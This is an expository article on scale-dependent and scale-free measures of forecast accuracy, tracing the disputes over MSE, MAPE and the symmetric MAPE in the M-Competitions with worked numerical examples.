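# Scale-dependent and scale-free measures of forecast accuracy, and the disputes over which to use in forecasting competitions

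## What a forecasting competition measures, and what scale does to the result

In a forecasting competition, many methods predict the same set of time series, and the organisers compare the predictions with what happened. A time series is a set of measurements of one quantity taken at regular intervals, such as a country's yearly output, a factory's monthly orders or a shop's daily sales of one brand of soap. The methods range from one-line rules to large machine-learning models. To rank them, the organisers need an accuracy measure, a formula that combines each method's thousands of errors into one number.

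Forecasters have argued for more than forty years about which accuracy formula to use, because the choice can change who wins a competition. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) reported the results of the first large competition and noted that the performance of the methods differed, "sometimes considerably", with the measure used. Much of the argument concerns scale. An error of 50 is negligible in a series of national output in millions of dollars, but very large in the sales of a product that sells ten units a week. Organisers who want one ranking over both series have to make the two errors comparable, and there are several ways to do this.

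Many of the disputes grew out of the M-Competitions, a sequence led by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis. The results of the first, M, came out in 1982 and covered 1001 time series. The M2 results followed in 1993, covering 29 series, and the M3 results in 2000, covering 3003. M4 ran in 2018 on 100,000 series. M5 ran from March to June 2020 on 42,840 series of sales at the American retailer Walmart, according to the University of Nicosia's *M5 competition* page. M6, in 2022 and 2023, used the live prices of 100 stocks and exchange-traded funds.

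### How a competition runs

The organisers split each series in two, give participants the earlier part, the history, and withhold the later values until the forecasts are in. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023), in *The M6 forecasting competition*, describe M, M3, M4 and M5 this way. They add that the organisers also withheld anything that would have let participants identify a series and recover the missing values.

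The forecast origin is the last date in the history, and the horizon is the period after it that participants must predict. In the 1982 competition the horizon was six years for the 181 yearly series, eight quarters for the 203 quarterly series and eighteen months for the 617 monthly series. A method that covered all of them produced 13,816 forecasts. Box-Jenkins modelling, in which an analyst studies the graph and correlations of each series before choosing a statistical model for it, took more than an hour per series on average. The organisers therefore let some participants forecast a sample of 111 series instead.

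Forecasts are tested on held-back observations because a method can match the past closely and still forecast badly. A curve with enough adjustable parameters will pass through every past observation and then produce absurd forecasts. SAS's *Rob Hyndman on measuring forecast accuracy* reports the statistician's advice to set aside about the last fifth of the observations when there is enough history, and never fewer than the longest forecast horizon of interest. A competition applies the same precaution, but its participants cannot see the held-back observations.

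M, M3, M4 and M5 each used a single origin per series, which is called fixed-origin evaluation. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, point out that this protects the withheld values well but gives only one forecast per series for each step ahead. If the withheld stretch happens to contain the Christmas season, the errors reflect that season. The alternative is a rolling origin, which moves forward through the series so that participants forecast again as new values arrive. M6 used a rolling origin, with twelve submission points four weeks apart. M2 had earlier used a partial version, with three rounds of updated data.

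Once the actual values are available, the organisers compute an error for every forecast, average the errors over the horizon for each series, and then average the results across series. Scale causes problems only in the second average, which combines errors from series with different scales.

### Errors, averages and naive forecasts

The forecast error is e = y − f, where y is the actual value in some period and f is the forecast for it. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) uses this convention. A forecast of 10 for a product that sells 8 has an error of −2. Some authors reverse the subtraction, as the textbook chapter *Error measures* does, so that a forecast above the outcome has a positive error. The sign matters when checking whether a method habitually forecasts too high or too low, but the three averages below discard it.

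For a horizon of h periods with errors e₁, e₂, … eₕ:

- The mean absolute error, MAE, is (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₕ|) / h.
- The mean squared error, MSE, is (e₁² + e₂² + … + eₕ²) / h.
- The root mean squared error, RMSE, is the square root of the MSE.

The MAE is the easiest to explain to an outsider, since it is the average size of the errors in the units of the data. The MSE and RMSE square the errors, which gives large ones extra weight. Suppose one method misses by 5 in both of two periods, and another misses by 1 and then by 9. Both have an MAE of 5, but their MSEs are 25 and 41, and their RMSEs are 5 and about 6.4. An organiser who picks a squared measure is treating a small miss and a large one as worse than two medium ones, which may or may not be true for the people who use the forecasts.

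None of these numbers means much alone. An MAE of 5 could be good on a volatile series and bad on a flat one, so forecasters compare it with the error of a simple benchmark method. The usual choice is the naive forecast, also called the random walk forecast, which predicts that every future value will equal the last one observed. If the history ends at 40, the naive forecast is 40 for every period in the horizon.

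In a random walk, each value is the previous value plus an unpredictable shock with an average of zero. Hewamalage and colleagues note that the naive forecast is in theory the best possible one for such a series, so a more elaborate method can beat it only by luck. Stock prices and wind speeds are close to random walks. Hewamalage and colleagues also warn that practitioners sometimes see the flat line of a naive forecast on a chart and mistake it for a malfunction.

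For data with a regular cycle, the fairer benchmark is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same season one cycle earlier. Next December's forecast is last December's value. If the history has n observations and the cycle has m periods, the forecast for step h is yₙ₊ₕ₋ₘ when h is at most m, and after that the last observed cycle repeats. The benchmark therefore depends on the choice of m. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026), which uses the seasonal naive forecast as its baseline, sets m to 12 for monthly data, 7 for daily data and 4 for weekly data. These correspond to cycles of a year, a week and roughly a month. An analyst who expected a yearly cycle in the weekly data would have set m to 52.

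### What a change of units does

An accuracy measure is scale-dependent if it changes when a series and its forecasts are multiplied by the same constant. Multiplying both by c turns each error y − f into cy − cf = c(y − f), so the MAE and RMSE are multiplied by |c| and the MSE by c². If a shop restates its takings in pence instead of pounds, c is 100, so an error of £3 becomes 300 pence and its square goes from 9 to 90,000.

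A measure A is scale-free if its value stays the same when the observations y and the forecasts f are multiplied by the same positive constant c, so that A(cy, cf) = A(y, f) for every such c. Negative constants do not come up in practice because a change of units leaves signs alone. If the formula also uses the history of the series, the history has to be multiplied by c as well.

On a single series a scale-dependent measure is perfectly safe. Switching from pounds to pence multiplies every method's MAE by 100, and the order of the methods stays as it was. Now suppose a competition has two series, a wheat harvest in tonnes and the number of visitors to a museum. Method A has the smaller MAE on the harvest, by 5 tonnes. Method B has the smaller MAE on the museum, by 40 visitors. If the organisers average the two MAEs for each method, B wins, because 40 is more than 5. If they first restate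 the harvest in kilograms, A's advantage there becomes 5000 and A wins easily. Nobody has changed a forecast. (Adding tonnes to visitors was never a sensible operation in the first place, but a computer will do it without complaint.)

The M2 competition used series with arbitrary scales. The companies that supplied most of its data wanted to keep their figures private, so the organisers multiplied the series by constants to disguise them. An average of MAEs over those series would have depended partly on the constants the organisers chose.

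The difficulty remains even when all the series share a unit. The M5 series all count units sold, but they range from one item in one shop to whole departments and stores. *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) warns that series with large numbers might dominate the comparison. Organisers sometimes want this, because a large miss on a large series costs more money. But in a study of which methods forecast well in general, it is hard to see why the harvest series should count for more than the museum series because of its units.

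### Adding a constant is a different matter

Some unit conversions add a constant as well as multiplying. Converting degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32. The constant does not affect the error, because it is added to both the actual value and the forecast and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The Math Doctors' *Percentage Change in Temperature?* shows the same for differences between temperatures, which are converted by multiplying by 1.8 alone.

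Suppose the forecast is 12°C and the actual temperature is 10°C. The absolute error is 2 degrees Celsius, or 3.6 degrees Fahrenheit. The percentage error is 20% in Celsius but 7.2% in Fahrenheit, where the actual value is 50. The percentage changes because converting to Fahrenheit adds 32 after multiplying by 1.8. Multiplying alone would leave it at 20%, since 3.6 is 20% of 18. A percentage error is therefore scale-free in the sense defined above, but it still depends on where the zero of the scale lies. For this reason, Armstrong and Collopy restrict percentage errors to data with a meaningful zero, such as sales or population. Kolassa, in a forum answer on the shortcomings of percentage errors, rules them out for temperature forecasts.

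Other scale-free measures are unchanged by the conversion. If a benchmark forecast 15°C for the same day, its error would be 5 degrees, and the ratio of the method's 2-degree error to it would be 0.4. In Fahrenheit the two errors are 3.6 and 9 degrees, and the ratio is still 0.4. Each error is a difference between two temperatures, so the 32 added in converting to Fahrenheit cancels before the division.

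### Three ways to remove scale

The main scale-free measures all divide an error by something in the same units, but they differ in the divisor. Dividing by the actual value gives a percentage error. Dividing by a benchmark forecast's error over the same periods gives a relative error, or a relative measure if the errors are averaged first. Dividing by the past variability of the series, usually the average error of a naive forecast on the historical data, gives a scaled error.

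The organisers have to use the same divisor for every method, and it is easy to make a mistake. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026), a study of forecasts on data from a working marketplace, reports one in its own analysis. The first run seemed to show that a rule for selecting forecasts did substantially worse than doing nothing, a plausible result with an apparently overwhelming test statistic. The researchers then found that they had divided the errors of the rule's blended forecast by the seasonal naive forecast's mean absolute error, but everything else by its root mean squared error. Mean absolute error is never larger than root mean squared error for the same set of errors, so the rule's error score came out too high by a constant factor, which accounted for the entire effect.

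### Two series and two methods

A small example shows how the choice of divisor changes a ranking. Two methods, P and Q, each forecast the next two periods of a large series, L, and a small one, S. The history of L is 1000, 1040, 1000, 1040, 1000, and the history of S is 10, 12, 10, 12, 10.

| Series | Actual values | Method | Forecasts | Errors | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1020, 1040 | P | 1010, 1030 | 10, 10 | 10 |
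| L | 1020, 1040 | Q | 990, 1010 | 30, 30 | 30 |
| S | 8, 10 | P | 12, 14 | −4, −4 | 4 |
| S | 8, 10 | Q | 9, 11 | −1, −1 | 1 |

P is better on L, and Q is better on S. Both results hold in any units. To name an overall winner, an organiser must first decide how much weight to give a one-unit error on L relative to a one-unit error on S, and they can't work that out from the table.

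## Averaging squared errors over unlike series: the dispute after the first M-Competition

The simplest choice is to average the errors in the data's original units, so that a one-unit error counts the same on L as on S. P then does much better than Q. Its pooled MAE, the average of its MAEs on the two series, is (10 + 4) / 2 = 7, against (30 + 1) / 2 = 15.5 for Q. Its pooled MSE is (100 + 16) / 2 = 58, against (900 + 1) / 2 = 450.5 for Q.

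If L were recorded in hundreds, its first actual value would be 10.2 instead of 1020. P's errors on L would shrink to 0.1 and Q's to 0.3, while the errors on S would stay the same.

| Units of L | MAE of P | MAE of Q | MSE of P | MSE of Q | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 7 | 15.5 | 58 | 450.5 | P |
| Dozens | 2.42 | 1.75 | 8.35 | 3.63 | Q |
| Hundreds | 2.05 | 0.65 | 8.005 | 0.545 | Q |

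Q now wins on both measures, although neither method's forecasts have changed. Even counting L in dozens would have been enough to put Q ahead. If the compilers multiply L by c, comparing the MAEs means comparing 10c + 4 for P with 30c + 1 for Q, so P wins only when c is above 0.15.

Squaring the errors makes the imbalance between series worse, because it squares the unit conversion factor too. Taking the square root of the pooled MSE doesn't help, because it leaves the ranking of the methods unchanged.

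### The Bayesian lead of 1982

The first M-Competition had the same problem with 1001 series instead of two. Makridakis and colleagues included the MSE among the five measures in their 1982 report, partly in response to suggestions about an earlier study. For each method, they averaged the squared errors over all the series, which ranged from parts of single firms to national output. They left out a few series on which a method's average percentage error exceeded 1000%. This removed some absurd forecasts but didn't address the series whose numbers were large.

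Robert Fildes of Manchester Business School ran a Bayesian method for the competition. It starts with a probability distribution over a model's parameters and revises it as each observation arrives. The method had the lowest MSE on both the full set of series and the sample of 111, but its results on the other measures were mediocre.

That last judgement comes from Everette Gardner, one of seven outside reviewers in Armstrong and Lusk (1983), *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)*, which also includes replies from most of the original participants. Two other reviewers objected to the MSE table itself. Michael Geurts pointed to two widely forecast series, the unemployment rate and gross national product, and wrote that averaging squared errors over both favours whichever model forecasts national product best. Paul Newbold observed that multiplying the observations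 in some of the series by 1000 would change the methods' relative scores. For that reason, he and Clive Granger had used the ratio of two methods' MSEs on each series in their own 1974 comparison.

Fildes agreed with the critics, although the measure had put his own entry first. He called the dependence on scale "a serious shortcoming" and proposed a geometric mean, which multiplies the series' squared errors together, instead of adding them, and takes a root. In the running example, the geometric mean of the two MSEs is 40 for P and 30 for Q. Recording L in hundreds changes these to 0.4 and 0.3, so their order doesn't change. By this measure, the Bayesian method no longer beat exponential smoothing, a family of simple methods that forecast from a weighted average of past values, with the most weight on the latest.

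Makridakis defended the averaging. He replied that all averages have problems and that accountants accept them, as when a company reports sales growth of 4.5% after combining tables, chairs and refrigerators. But accountants convert these products into money before adding them, and nobody had found a common unit for national product and the unemployment rate. He also argued that any problems with averaging affect all methods equally. That is incorrect, since in the running example the same change of units moves Q from last place to first.

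### Five series out of 1001

In *A tale of forecasting 1001 series: The Bayesian knight strikes again*, the economist Arnold Zellner (1986) claimed that the Bayesian method was the most accurate in the M-Competition. According to Armstrong and Collopy, he based this claim on the method having the lowest RMSE.

Armstrong and Collopy report that the statistician Chris Chatfield went back to the competition's data and found, in a 1988 paper, that five of the 1001 series dominated the RMSE rankings. In *Forecasting and loss functions*, Fildes and Makridakis (1988) similarly concluded that good MSE performance in the competition came solely from a small number of series, and that the cause was scale. Neither had an obvious motive for finding this, since Fildes had run the winning entry and Makridakis had defended the averages five years earlier.

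So few series could matter so much if their errors were far larger than the rest. If 996 series have typical errors of 1 and five have typical errors of 1000, the five account for about 83% of the total absolute error and 99.98% of the total squared error. A method that forecast the other 996 perfectly would barely reduce its total squared error.

The Bayesian method's lead on MSE is evidence only about its accuracy on a handful of large series. Fildes's geometric mean suggests that, over the whole collection, the method was about as accurate as much simpler ones.

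The MSE table was also used in a separate argument about whether forecasters should combine methods. Makridakis recommended a simple average of six methods' forecasts. Gardner disagreed, partly because three versions of exponential smoothing that allow for a trend consistently beat the average on MSE. He also noted that the average had no advantage on the median percentage error. Robert Winkler replied that the average had beaten each individual method on between 53% and 70% of the series, depending on the method. Both men could be right if the average usually won but lost badly on a few series with large values. Given the 1988 findings, Winkler's count looks like the better guide for someone forecasting an ordinary series.

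In the commentaries printed with Armstrong and Collopy (1992), *Generalization and Communication Issues in the Use of Error Measures*, Chatfield wanted readers to disregard the competition's MSE results. He thought the MSE perfectly reasonable for a single series, but "disastrous" when a researcher averages the raw values over many series. In the same commentaries, Stephen Taylor said that researchers in finance avoid this problem by taking logarithms of prices before computing an RMSE. Multiplying a series by c adds log c to the logs of both the actual value and the forecast, which cancels in the error. This works only for series that stay above zero, and the result is close to a percentage error. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, went further than Chatfield and included "do not use Mean Square Error" among his general principles for testing methods.

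### Why forecasters liked squared errors

Armstrong had helped to document the measure's popularity twenty years earlier. Carbone and Armstrong (1982), in *Evaluation of Extrapolative Forecasting Methods*, surveyed people at the first International Symposium on Forecasting, in Quebec City. They asked everyone at the general meeting to write down the criteria they would use to evaluate methods that forecast a series from its own past. They kept 145 of the 206 replies, 70 from academics and 75 from practitioners. Most of the discarded replies came from people who had not said which group they belonged to.

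Thirty academics and 20 practitioners named the MSE, more than any other accuracy measure. Twelve academics and 14 practitioners named the mean absolute error, and 15 academics and 7 practitioners named the mean absolute percentage error. One respondent named the geometric MSE.

Armstrong and Collopy describe the result as a preference for the RMSE and take it as a sign that forecasters of the early 1980s did not appreciate the need for unit-free measures. The survey supports this only weakly. Its question was open-ended and concerned criteria in general, not averaging over series. Someone who wrote "MSE" may have been thinking of one series at a time, where the measure does no harm. The 50 people who gave that answer were also only about a third of the 145 surveyed.

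Squared errors appealed partly out of habit. Statisticians usually fit a model by least squares, choosing the parameters that minimize the squared errors on past data, and Makridakis and colleagues report that the competition's participants did the same. It can seem unfair to fit a method by one standard and judge it by another. Newbold asked why everyone estimates with squared errors if absolute errors are what matter. Fildes and Makridakis answered that people use any one forecast for so many purposes that matching the two standards is impractical. They also saw little evidence that matching them would change how methods compare.

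Gardner, then a supply officer in the US Navy, had a better argument. Avoiding large errors is often more important than having a small typical error, he wrote, and the MSE was the only measure in the competition that gave large errors extra weight. He offered three cases:

- In production planning, a factory can absorb a modest error with overtime, layoffs or subcontracting. It cannot quickly add capacity. If demand far exceeds the forecast, the firm loses market share before it can catch up, and if demand falls far short, output may drop below the break-even point.
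- In budgeting, a large error disrupts any operation that has to run on a fixed sum.
- In stock control, firms set their safety stock, the reserve they hold against unexpected demand, according to the variability of the forecast errors, which they compute from the MSE or something equivalent.

The stock case is the most exact of the three. A firm that holds a reserve of twice the RMSE would hold 10 units after two misses of 5, but about 12.8 after misses of 1 and 9, even though the MAE is the same. The larger reserve takes up more warehouse space and ties up more money.

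All three cases concern one planner with one series, or a few similar ones. Gardner knew that the competition's series had very different levels, and suggested grouping them by size. He still thought the pooled figures gave "some idea of the stability" of each method. That is doubtful, because a pooled MSE gives the most weight to numerically large errors, whether or not they are large for the planner concerned. In the running example, P forecasts sales of 12 on S when the shop sells 8. The error is half of actual sales and adds 16 to P's total of squared errors. Q's first forecast on L is off by only about 3% but adds 900 to Q's total.

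The MSE is also unstable on a single series, where scale plays no part. David Pack, a forecaster at Union Carbide, took a standard series of airline passenger numbers and forecast it with one model from seven starting points. The MSE from the worst starting point was 2.4 times that from the best over the first twelve months, and 4.9 times over the following twelve. Armstrong and Collopy later compared six measures and found that rankings by RMSE agreed least from one sample of series to another. The M-Competition's use of a single starting point per series may help to explain this.

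### Levels, differences and a proposed replacement

Clements and Hendry (1993), in *On the limitations of comparing mean squared forecast errors*, raised a different objection, that the ranking of methods by MSE can reverse when the same forecasts are expressed as differences rather than levels. Levels are the values themselves, and differences are the changes from each period to the next. If the last observation is 100, a forecast of 105 and then 108 contains the same information as a forecast of a rise of 5 and then a rise of 3.

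Suppose two new methods, V and W, each forecast two periods ahead from two starting points.

| | V | W |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in levels, first start | 3, 3 | 2, −2 |
| Errors in levels, second start | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |
| MSE of levels | 5 | 2.5 |
| Errors in differences, first start | 3, 0 | 2, −4 |
| Errors in differences, second start | 1, −2 | 1, 0 |
| MSE of differences | 3.5 | 5.25 |

W is more accurate on levels, but V is more accurate on differences. The error in the forecast change from the first period to the second is e₂ − e₁, so V's two misses of 3 in the same direction cancel, while W's miss of 2 followed by a miss of −2 becomes a miss of −4. For forecasts one period ahead, the two rankings agree, because the forecaster already knows the last value and the error in the level is therefore the same as the error in the difference.

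Clements and Hendry proposed a measure that does not change between the two versions, the generalized forecast error second moment, or GFESM. It uses the products of errors at different steps ahead as well as their squares. For a horizon of two periods it is

GFESM = (average of e₁²) × (average of e₂²) − (average of e₁e₂)².

For V this gives 5 × 5 − 4² = 9 in levels and 5 × 2 − (−1)² = 9 in differences. For W it gives 2.5 × 2.5 − (−1.5)² = 4 in levels and 2.5 × 8 − (−4)² = 4 in differences. W has the lower value both times. With more periods, the GFESM is the determinant of the matrix of average products of every pair of errors. Differencing does not change the determinant, and changing the units multiplies it by the same factor for every method.

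In principle this measure can also handle unlike series, since an analyst can put the errors from all of them into one large matrix, but doing so requires a lot of data. The matrix needs a row for every step ahead on every series, and its determinant is zero unless there are at least as many starting points as rows. In a competition with one starting point per series, every method would therefore score zero. The organisers could average the separate series' matrices instead, but then the large series would dominate again. Even with enough starting points to avoid zero, the measure becomes unreliable when they are few.

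In 1995 Armstrong and Fildes rejected the proposal in *Correspondence On the Selection of Error Measures for Comparisons Among Forecasting Methods*. They argued that Clements and Hendry had judged measures by invariance alone, ignoring other important criteria, and had illustrated their case with simulated data whose relation to real series was unclear. They also argued that earlier empirical work had shown the MSE to be unsuitable for comparisons, which undermined a measure built on it.

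The third ground is only half convincing. The main charge against the MSE in the 1980s was that it depended on scale, and the GFESM avoids this problem when the analyst has enough data to compute it properly. But it is still sensitive to a few extreme errors because it uses squared errors. The first ground is stronger. A warehouse planner needs to know the level of demand, while someone forecasting economic growth needs to know the change. They have good reason to prefer different methods, and a measure that gives both the same answer hides a difference that matters to them. Econometricians did not drop the idea, however. Hendry (2008), in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, still discussed the invariance of accuracy measures among the subject's basic concepts.

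### When the units are the right weights

A planner with one series, in any of Gardner's three cases, could use the RMSE. Over several series, a scale-dependent measure is appropriate when a one-unit error costs the same on each. A firm with too much or too little stock loses dollars, and Armstrong and Collopy, who advise against using the RMSE to compare methods across series, grant that it is more useful to decision makers than a percentage.

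Suppose L and S are the sales of two products, and each unit of error costs the shop £1 for either product. Over the two periods P misses by 28 units in all and Q by 62, so P is the cheaper method and it is correct to rank it first, as the original units do. If S is instead an expensive machine and L a box of screws, so that an error costs £100 a unit on S and still £1 on L, P's errors cost £820 and Q's £260, and Q should rank first. The units used to record L no longer matter, because the cost per recorded unit changes with them.

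Makridakis justified the M-Competition with a case of this kind. He imagined a manufacturer with about a thousand items and inventory costs of half a billion dollars a year, for which a 10% gain in accuracy might save $50 million. That saving follows only if the firm measures accuracy in money, because a method could cut the average percentage error by 10% by improving forecasts of the cheapest items and save almost nothing.

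Measuring errors in money settles how to weight the series, but the firm still has to choose between absolute and squared errors. If the cost grows in proportion to the error, the MAE in pounds is the right measure. The MSE in pounds treats one error of £1000 as equal to a hundred errors of £100, even though the hundred add up to £10,000. Limited capacity may justify that within one factory, but it is much harder to justify across a whole catalogue, where £1000 can be an ordinary week's error on one product and a year's sales of another.

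## Dividing by the actual value: percentage errors and the argument over symmetry

Few competitions can price their errors in money, because nobody knows what a misjudged museum crowd costs compared with a misjudged wheat harvest. The usual substitute is to express each error as a percentage of the actual value. For n forecasts, the mean absolute percentage error is

MAPE = 100 × (|e₁|/|y₁| + |e₂|/|y₂| + … + |eₙ|/|yₙ|) / n.

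The median absolute percentage error (MdAPE) is the middle value of the same n percentages, or the average of the middle two when n is even. The values for the running example are as follows.

| Method | L, first period | L, second period | S, first period | S, second period | MAPE | MdAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.98% | 0.96% | 50% | 40% | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| Q | 2.94% | 2.88% | 12.5% | 10% | 7.1% | 6.5% |

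Q wins on both measures, and recording L in dozens or hundreds would not change any of the figures. P is still three times as accurate as Q on L, but its advantage there is only about 2 percentage points, while Q's advantage on S is 34 points. *Error measures* points out that the MAPE is a weighted sum of absolute errors, with weights inversely proportional to the actual values. In the first period the actual values are 1020 for L and 8 for S, so an organiser who chooses the MAPE is counting a one-unit error on S 127.5 times as much as one on L, whether or not anyone has worked out the ratio.

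### Small, zero and negative values

The weight rises without limit as the actual value approaches zero. A forecast of €2 for electricity that costs €0.50 has a percentage error of 300%. A forecast of €80 for a price of €100 is off by 13 times as much, but its percentage error is only 20%. According to *Revisiting Day-ahead Electricity Price* (2024), periods of low prices usually dominate the MAPE in that market. Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, found the same problem in 6882 sales forecasts from a consumer-goods manufacturer, where percentage errors above 100% were common, often just because sales were low.

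Low sales volumes can also distort comparisons over time. One survey suggested that companies' average MAPE had risen from about 15% to 24% over two decades. Paul Goodwin, writing in the practitioner journal Foresight (2025), advised caution because only 86 of 480 questionnaires came back. Companies had also added many products over the period, which may have reduced the sales of each one, and lower sales alone can raise the MAPE.

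*Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions* (2025) gives an example with predictions for areas of very different sizes. Every area starts with an absolute percentage error of 2. When the errors shrink everywhere except in the smallest area, the MAPE rises to 2.5. When the percentage errors generally shrink but the prediction for the largest area becomes much worse, the MAPE falls slightly, to 1.97. Demographers face this problem whenever they forecast villages and cities together. In *On the validity of MAPE as a measure of population forecast accuracy*, Tayman and Swanson (1999) argued against demographers' habit of relying on the MAPE alone.

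The percentage error is undefined when the actual value is zero. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared language models' predictions of how many students would complete various academic programmes with the true numbers, and 209 of the 608 true numbers were zero. Some forecasting software skips such cases. If nothing sells, the MAPE is then the same whether the forecast was 100 or 1000, although the larger forecast could leave ten times as much unsold stock. Some forecasters instead divide by the forecast, which is less often zero. Kolassa (2023), in *How We Deal with Zero Actuals Has a Huge Impact*, warned that the method chosen for handling zeros changes both the MAPE and the forecast that minimizes it.

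Negative values cause trouble even though the formula ignores their sign, because a series that crosses zero can take values very close to it. A company's profit may pass through 1 as it falls from 50 to −50. A forecast that misses by 20 has a percentage error of 40% when the profit is 50 and 2000% when it is 1, although nothing special happens to the company at 1. Temperatures in Celsius have the further problem that their zero point is arbitrary.

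The median is less affected by these problems. In a list of 100 percentage errors, 49 could be infinite and the MdAPE would still be an ordinary number. Armstrong and Collopy recommended it for comparisons over many series. But the size of the largest errors doesn't affect the median, even when those errors did real damage. Davydenko and Fildes cite several studies in which experts' adjustments to a computer's sales forecasts improved the MdAPE but worsened the MAPE. That could happen if the adjustments usually helped a little and occasionally went badly wrong, or if the bad ones merely fell in months with low sales. A manager would need to know which of these happened before deciding whether to stop the adjustments.

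### From the adjusted MAPE to the sMAPE

If forecasts can't be negative, one that is too low has a percentage error of at most 100%, while the error of one that is too high has no limit. Armstrong wrote in a 1985 book that the MAPE has "a bias favoring estimates that are below the actual values", so a method that habitually forecasts low can score best on it. He proposed an adjusted MAPE, which divides each error by the average of the actual value and the forecast. A forecast of zero then has an error of 200%, and an extremely high forecast has an error close to 200% but never above it.

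Makridakis (1993), in *Accuracy measures*, proposed almost the same formula without crediting Armstrong and called it the symmetric MAPE, or sMAPE. It later served as a main measure in M3 and M4. When no actual value or forecast is negative, each forecast contributes

100 × |y − f| / ((y + f) / 2),

and the sMAPE is the average of these contributions. In the running example it is 18.8% for P and 6.8% for Q, so Q still wins. P gains more from the change of measure because its forecasts on S are too high. Including them raises the divisors from 8 and 10 to 10 and 12.

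When a forecast is negative, the form of the divisor matters, and authors have written it in several ways. Rob Hyndman collected them in *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on his blog, Hyndsight. Here is what each version gives for an actual value of 10 and two bad forecasts, −8 and −12.

| Version | Divisor | Forecast of −8 | Forecast of −12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, 1985, and the M3 report, 2000 | Average of y and f | 1800% | −2200% |
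| Flores, 1986 | Sum of y and f | 900% | −1100% |
| Makridakis, 1993 | Average of y and f, ignoring its sign | 1800% | 2200% |
| Chen and Yang, 2004 | Average of y and f, ignoring the sign of each | 200% | 200% |

Under Armstrong's version, a method could lower its average error by forecasting −12 for a value of 10. Armstrong nevertheless gave the range as 0 to 200. The M3 report gave it as −200 to 200, and Flores gave an upper limit of 100 for his halved version. All three are wrong when negative numbers are allowed. Chen and Yang, who did not multiply by 100, correctly gave a maximum of 2.

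The differences mattered in M3, where every actual value was positive but some forecasts were negative. Hyndman could not reproduce the published M3 results with any of the definitions. The confusion persists in current software. *SMAPE*, a documentation page for the permetrics programming library, lists four variants to remove the ambiguity, but it credits Armstrong's 1985 book with a divisor that ignores the sign of each value. By Hyndman's account, Armstrong never published that version.

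### What the two sides meant by symmetry

Makridakis objected to the MAPE because swapping the forecast and the actual value changes it. If the actual value is 150 and the forecast is 100, the percentage error is 50/150, or 33%. If the actual value is 100 and the forecast is 150, it is 50/100, or 50%. The sMAPE is 50/125, or 40%, in both cases.

Goodwin and Lawton (1999), in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric MAPE*, replied that the new measure was the asymmetric one. If 100 units sell, forecasts of 110 and 90 both have a MAPE of 10%, but their sMAPEs are 9.5% (10/105) and 10.5% (10/95). The gap is much wider for large errors. Forecasts of 190 and 10 both have a MAPE of 90%, but their sMAPEs are 62% and 164%. Goodwin and Lawton also showed that the sMAPE does not always rise with the absolute error. A forecast of 111 has an sMAPE of 10.4%, slightly lower than the 10.5% for the forecast of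 90, although it misses by one unit more. Anne Koehler repeated the objection in 2001 in a commentary on M3.

The arithmetic was correct on all sides, but Goodwin, Lawton and Koehler wanted equal differences from the actual value to count equally, while Armstrong and Makridakis wanted this for equal ratios. Neither Armstrong nor Makridakis put it that way. Chen, Twycross and Garibaldi, in *A new accuracy measure based on bounded relative error*, argue that Makridakis's example departs from Armstrong's idea. Armstrong held the actual value fixed and compared the worst possible underforecast, zero, with the worst possible overforecast, which is infinite, whereas Makridakis changed the actual value.

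For a scale-free measure, though, the two ideas are consistent. In Makridakis's case, the actual value is 100 and the forecast is 150. Multiplying both by 1.5 gives an actual value of 150 and a forecast of 225, and leaves a scale-free measure unchanged. His demand therefore means that when the actual value is 150, forecasts of 100 and 225 should count as equally large errors, because one is too low and the other too high by the same factor of 1.5. Armstrong's zero and infinity are the limits that such pairs of forecasts approach as the factor grows.

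No sensible measure can satisfy both those who want equal differences to count equally and those who want equal ratios to count equally. When the actual value is 100, a forecast of 50 is off by the same difference as a forecast of 150 and by the same ratio as a forecast of 200, so a measure that satisfied both sides would have to rate 150 and 200 as equally bad.

The choice therefore depends on the consequences of the errors. A shop that loses the same amount on each unsold item as on each missed sale should give equal weight to over-forecasts and under-forecasts that miss by the same number of items. Someone forecasting a quantity that grows by multiplication, such as the number of cases early in an epidemic, may care more about the ratio of the forecast to the actual value. Hyndman also thinks the choice depends on the problem, so he sees little use in the debate about symmetry.

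That seems too dismissive, because the sMAPE's name still misleads people. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) states that overestimates and underestimates of the same size contribute identically to it, and recommends it for inventory management, among other uses, for that reason. The forecasts of 110 and 90 show that this is false. Even Hyndman and Koehler got the MAPE's asymmetry backwards in their 2006 article, where they wrote that it penalizes positive errors more heavily. Hyndman explains that they were probably thinking of a forecast that is too high as a positive error, although their own definition makes it negative.

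### The renewed debate of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, forty years after Armstrong's book, issue 78 of Foresight carried a special feature on the symmetric MAPE. Hyndman (2025), in *Errors on Percentage Errors*, opened it with the history. Smyl (2025), in *Sparse-Proof sMAPE*, proposed a new variant, the msMAPE, intended to cope better with both large values and intermittent series, provided no values are negative. Kolassa (2025), in *Know Your Errors!*, responded by urging forecasters to use simulation to find out how any error measure behaves in a variety of situations.

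According to Chen and colleagues, Chen and Yang tried to repair the sMAPE near zero as early as 2004 by adding a term to the divisor, and called this version the msMAPE. *Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction* (2026) altered the divisor with a constant of 0.1 because its data had values close to zero. A fixed constant stops the divisor from reaching zero, but it makes the measure scale-dependent again. A constant of 0.1 represents a tenth of an item if a firm counts its sales in single items, but a hundred items if it counts them in thousands.

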